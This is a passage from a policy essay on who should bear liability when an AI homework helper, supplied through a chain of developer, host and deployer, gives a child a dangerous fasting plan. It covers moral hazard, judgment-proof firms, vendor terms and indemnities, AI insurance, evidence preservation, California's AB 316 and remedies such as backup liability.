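A change in aviation law tested how people behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. American makers of small aircraft had complained for years about the cost of lawsuits, some over decades-old aircraft. Cessna stopped building small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most product liability claims against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production.

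In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to compare aircraft that the act had exempted with those it had not. Aircraft became less likely to have an accident after their manufacturers' liability ended. Helland and Tabarrok also studied pilots' and owners' behavior directly and found signs that they had become more careful. They attribute the change to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. An owner who could no longer expect the manufacturer to compensate his family had more reason to maintain the plane and avoid bad weather.

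This is the strongest evidence here that protecting an upstream firm can improve safety, but it measures only one side of the response. The manufacturers had built the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change their design, so ending their liability removed few precautions on those planes. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded is similar. A model on A's own servers is different, because A can improve it every week, and exempting A would remove one of its reasons to do so.

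The aircraft result also depends on who was flying. Pilots have training, know that flying is dangerous and can cancel a trip. If a doctor who uses an AI system to help with diagnosis could no longer sue its developer, she might respond as the pilots did and check its advice more carefully. The 14-year-old with the fasting plan didn't know that the advice was dangerous, so taking away her family's claim against A probably wouldn't make her more careful.

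## Will the liable firm pay, and can the victim prove the case?

The child's family may keep its right to sue every firm in the chain and still collect very little, because Firm C may not have the money and the family may be unable to show whose mistake led to the fasting plan. A firm that doesn't expect to pay for an injury also has less reason to prevent it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose C owns $1 million, and its homework helper has a 1% chance each year of giving many pupils dangerous diet plans and causing $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but C can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10,000. If C could remove the risk by spending $50,000 a year on testing, society would gain a net $50,000 a year, but C would refuse. It would buy the tests only if it owned more than $5 million.

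Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this gap can lead a firm with few assets to take too little care, and also to enter a business that does more harm than good, because the firm ignores most of the harm.

The problem is somewhat smaller under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose C owns $6 million and the tests cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2% instead of removing it. Under strict liability, C expects to lose $60,000 a year without the tests and $62,000 with them ($50,000 for the tests plus $12,000 in expected liability), so it skips them. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so C buys the tests because they cost $50,000 and save it $60,000.

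A rich firm can behave like a poor one if victims rarely win. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates defendants who can't pay from those nobody identifies. If Firm A has billions but victims can prove its part in only one case in ten, its expected loss from the same $10 million risk is also $10,000 a year. Better evidence would raise that expected loss, but making A buy insurance would not.

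### What the firms agree among themselves

If every firm could always pay, it might hardly matter which one the law made liable, because the firms could shift the cost among themselves through prices and contracts. But a small deployer usually accepts the developer's standard terms rather than negotiating.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* generally limit what either side can claim from the other to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The cap covers negligence and product liability as far as the law allows. Suppose Anthropic were Firm A and C paid it $2,000 a month. If the family won $1 million from C because of a fault in the model, C could claim at most $24,000 from Anthropic. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an online summary, gives the same 12-month limit for OpenAI's business customers.

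Anthropic's cap does not apply to the indemnities that it and its customers give each other. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their paid use of its models infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers promise to defend Anthropic against claims related to what they or their users type, or to use that breaks its policies. The child typed the question about losing weight, so Anthropic could argue that C must cover the family's whole claim against it. C could reply that the promise doesn't apply to the extent that Anthropic broke the law or the agreement. If Anthropic won, it could recover the full cost of the injury from C, while C could recover only $24,000 from Anthropic.

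The copyright indemnities have conditions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the indemnity from customers who switch off its filters, and so does a Google clause copied in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers both its training data and the models' output.

| Supplier | What the copyright indemnity covers | How a customer can lose it |
|---|---|---|
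| Anthropic | Paid use of its services, including claims over training data, and the output | By changing the output, combining it with other technology, supplying infringing material or using output it should know infringes |
| OpenAI | Output from its API | By disabling, ignoring or not using filters or safety features, changing the output or combining it with other companies' products |
| Google | Training data and generated output | By disregarding, disabling or circumventing filters or source citations, or using output after a rights holder complains |

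Anthropic's terms have no separate condition about filters, but a customer that breaks the agreement can lose the cover too. These conditions give C a reason to leave a copyright filter on, but less reason to leave a diet filter on, because the indemnities don't cover bodily injury. C may also have less copyright cover than it expects, because a homework helper combines a developer's model with C's own software. Anthropic withdraws cover only to the extent that a claim arises from the combination, while OpenAI's exclusion has no such limit.

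Deployers also take on duties. Anthropic's customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, and must warn users to check factual statements. xAI requires business customers to include an acceptable use policy in their agreements with users. OpenAI makes users of its agents responsible for supervising the agents and for what the agents do, including purchases. A supplier can enforce such terms in court, as xAI has tried to do against one of its users.

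C may be bound by the developer's terms even when it uses a separate host. Anthropic's terms for customers who used its models through Google's Vertex platform created a direct contract between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, 2024). Under terms like these, C could owe duties to both A and B.

None of these agreements binds Mr Hale, the teacher whom the helper falsely accused of theft, because he accepted no terms. A cap between A and C therefore can't reduce what he may claim from either. The child may have clicked "agree" on C's terms, but American courts generally let minors cancel their contracts. The agreements mainly determine which firm bears the loss after the victim has collected. But after a $10 million accident, C's promise to cover A would be worth at most $1 million, and the victims may already have collected that money.

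### Insurance

Full insurance would cost C about $100,000 a year, even if the insurer charged only for the expected harm. Nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a firm which cares only about its average profit would therefore not buy insurance. A more cautious firm might, but only if it had enough assets to protect.

Firms that want cover may also find that their ordinary policy excludes AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general business liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while another removes it only for defamation and similar harms. If C's insurer added the broader exclusion, C's policy would not pay for harm caused by the fasting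 plan.

Specialist insurers offer some cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before insuring it. This cover suits a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It is less suited to rare harms, because a homework helper can perform as expected and still give one child in a million a fasting plan. AIUC, an American start-up, ties its cover for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard.

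Insurers have reason to be wary of AI because one fault can lead to many claims at once. Car accidents mostly happen independently, but a thousand deployers may use the same model. If each paid $100,000 a year to insure the risk in C's example, the insurer would collect $100 million a year. If one faulty update caused an accident at each, the insurer would owe $10 billion. Checking each deployer's age limits would not remove that risk, because the fault would be in A's model.

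### Tracing the fasting plan

The family's lawyer might begin by typing the child's question into the helper again. If the model gives the plan only once in 500 attempts, a lawyer who asks 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The lawyer would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The model may also have changed since the injury. Under a version of its agreement for government buyers, OpenAI can update its services periodically and promises to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the services can do. C might not know that an update had changed how the model answers questions about food. Developers often let customers choose a version identified by its date, but they eventually retire old versions.

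Records from the day of the injury are therefore better evidence, and several firms hold parts of them.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The child and C | Her stated age and the helper's exact words | Until she and C delete it |
| C's instructions and settings | C | Whether C told the model to send health questions to an adult | As long as C keeps old versions |
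| The request C sent to B | C and B | Whether C passed on her age | Depends on both firms' policies |
| The filter's result | B | Whether the filter missed the plan or C had switched it off | Depends on B's policy |
| The model's weights | A | Whether the model gives the plan without C's changes | Until A deletes that version |
| Safety tests | A | Whether A knew about the problem | Depends on A's policy |

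If the request did not include the child's age, the evidence points to C. If it did include the age and B's filter was working as B had promised, the next step would be Hacker and Holweg's comparison of A's original model with C's fine-tuned version. More than one firm may have failed. For example, C might have left out the age while B's filter missed a plan that was unsafe for anyone.

Some of these records may be deleted before the family finds a lawyer. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google may log a customer's prompts if its automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, and it keeps the logged prompts for up to 30 days. Google would not create this kind of log for a conversation the classifiers missed, so a family could have the least evidence when detection failed.

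Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, including prompts and answers, unless the law requires it to keep them. C might make such a request simply to protect pupils' privacy. American courts generally expect firms to preserve relevant evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit, and can penalise firms that destroy it. The family should therefore write to all three firms quickly, but it may know only C's name at first.

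*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", a record that traces information from its source through the system's output to any action and its effects. The record also includes each handoff of work from one AI agent to another. In the homework chain, A, B and C would need to attach the same reference number to each request so that an investigator could match their logs.

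Keeping every conversation for years would make tracing easier, but it would also leave three firms with sensitive records about children's health. They could reduce this risk by keeping only the time, the model version, the filter's result and whether C had supplied an age. Such a record could show that the age was missing or the filter was disabled, but engineers couldn't use it to rerun the child's question, so the family might still need her own copy of the conversation.

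Agents that act across several organisations are harder to trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Two companies' agents might also together cause harm that neither company foresaw.

Courts can help victims by shifting some of the burden of proof to the firm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* favours presuming a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The firm would then have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU's new product liability rules contain narrower presumptions. Either approach gives firms a reason to keep good records, but a careful firm whose records are incomplete may have to pay for an injury it didn't cause.

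### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so firms can't use that argument to avoid the question of which of them was at fault. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The rule could cover A, B and C, as well as a school that used the helper.

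The law mostly guards against an argument that defendants might make in future. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. It cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt.

The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A could argue that C's fine-tuning caused the fasting plan, or that nobody could have foreseen it. C could blame A's latest update, and B could show that C had turned off the filter.

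The law forbids A from avoiding liability by claiming that the model made its own decision, but A can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model's behavior. This argument about foreseeability may come close to the forbidden one, and courts will have to distinguish them. The family must still prove every part of its case, as it would have before the law.

A can save money by blaming C, even if C is bankrupt. In an ordinary negligence case in California, each defendant owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, although the victim can collect medical costs and lost earnings from any of them. If the family's damages for pain and suffering were $400,000 and A persuaded a jury to raise C's share of the fault from 40% to 70%, the amount the family couldn't collect from a bankrupt C would rise by $120,000.

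### Three remedies

In the earlier example, the helper could cause $10 million in harm, and a $50,000 precaution would remove the risk. Lawmakers could make C buy insurance, require it to hold a minimum amount of assets, or make A pay whatever C can't. The table assumes that C stays in business wherever the rule allows it and that the family can prove its case.

| Rule | Does C take the precaution? | Who would pay after an accident? |
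|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | No | C pays $1 million; victims bear $9 million |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check C's precautions | Yes | No accident occurs |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can't check | No | The insurer pays $10 million |
| Minimum assets of just over $5 million | C may not sell the helper | No accident occurs |
| Backup liability, and A can check | Yes, if A demands it | No accident occurs |
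| Backup liability, and A can't check | No | C pays $1 million; A pays $9 million |

Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can link the premium to how much care the firm takes. The insurer might charge C $100,000 without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so C would save money by spending the $50,000 on the precaution. An insurer can easily check whether a filter is running, but would find it harder to tell whether C's staff read complaints properly.

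If the insurer can't see how careful C is, requiring insurance can make the helper more dangerous. If the precaution cost only $8,000, an uninsured C would buy it to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. With full insurance at a fixed premium, C would gain nothing from the precaution. Victims would still receive their money, and the premium would still discourage C from selling a helper whose expected harm exceeded its benefits. But if no insurer would cover generative AI, requiring insurance would effectively ban it.

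Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that a minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that would take too little care, but also excludes some that should be allowed to operate. A five-person company might be willing to spend $50,000 on safety and earn far more than that from a useful product, yet not have $5 million in assets. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is therefore lower than the full amount of the harm. Owners can also sometimes put assets out of victims' reach, so the state may have to keep checking that firms still hold them.

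He adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product. That objection is weak here, since parents rarely see the danger and Mr Hale isn't a customer. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that when people control the size of the harm instead of its probability, it can be best to ban those who could not pay for it. C has some control over the size, because it can test the helper with a hundred pupils before offering it to a million.

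Under backup liability, A pays the damages that C can't. A would expect to pay $90,000 a year for a customer like C, so it would have good reason to make the $50,000 precaution a condition of sale. If A had a thousand such customers and could check each for $5,000, it would spend $5 million to avoid expected payments of $90 million. In practice, most customers would probably be less dangerous than C, and A would have to find out which ones were worth checking.

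If A couldn't check, it might charge every customer $90,000 more or stop supplying small companies. The higher price would also leave C with only $910,000 to lose, which would slightly weaken C's incentive to be careful. Partial backup liability can therefore sometimes work better. A might also sell access through a subsidiary with few assets, and the law would then have to make the parent company liable.

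Insurance and backup liability can supply the money, but a family still has to prove its claim. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to pooled funds that can pay even when causation is in doubt. The American vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on each dose, makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the child's hospital bill without anyone establishing whether A, B or C had failed. But if every firm paid the same charge per answer, however careful it was, the charge would give firms no reason to make their answers safer.
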